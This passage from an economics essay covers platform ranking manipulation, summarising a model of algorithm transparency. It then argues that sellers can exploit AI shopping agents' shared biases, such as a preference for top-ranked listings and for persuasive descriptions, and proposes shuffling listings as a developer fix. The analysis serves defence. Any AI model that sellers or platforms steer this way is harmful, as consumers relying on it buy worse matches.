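Antitrust cases usually depend on coordination, and there is none here. Another possible remedy is to make platforms explain their rankings, but Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026), in *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, find that this can help or hurt. In their model, a platform knows which of two products suits the shopper but earns more on one of them. If the shopper understands the ranking, the platform can use it to influence how far the shopper searches. When the more profitable product is moderately likely to suit the shopper, the top position becomes a sign of a good match, and transparency helps. When that product is unlikely to suit the shopper, the platform sometimes puts the worse match first to encourage the shopper to keep looking, and shoppers who can't look further buy the worse match.

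An agent's biases are easier to exploit when many shoppers use agents built on the same model. Human shoppers differ, so a trick that works on one may fail on another, but copies of the same model tend to respond in the same way across millions of purchases. A platform or seller can find out what sells through ordinary testing, without understanding the bias.

Because a few agents place most agent orders, one developer's correction can also protect a large share of users. In Affonso's simulation, the agent's preference for top-ranked listings caused most of the harm. When that preference and the other biases were removed and the agent responded only to persuasive descriptions, consumers did about 10% better than in the fair market. A developer could weaken the preference by shuffling the listings differently for each user before the model compares them, though the platform would still decide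 which listings the agent receives.
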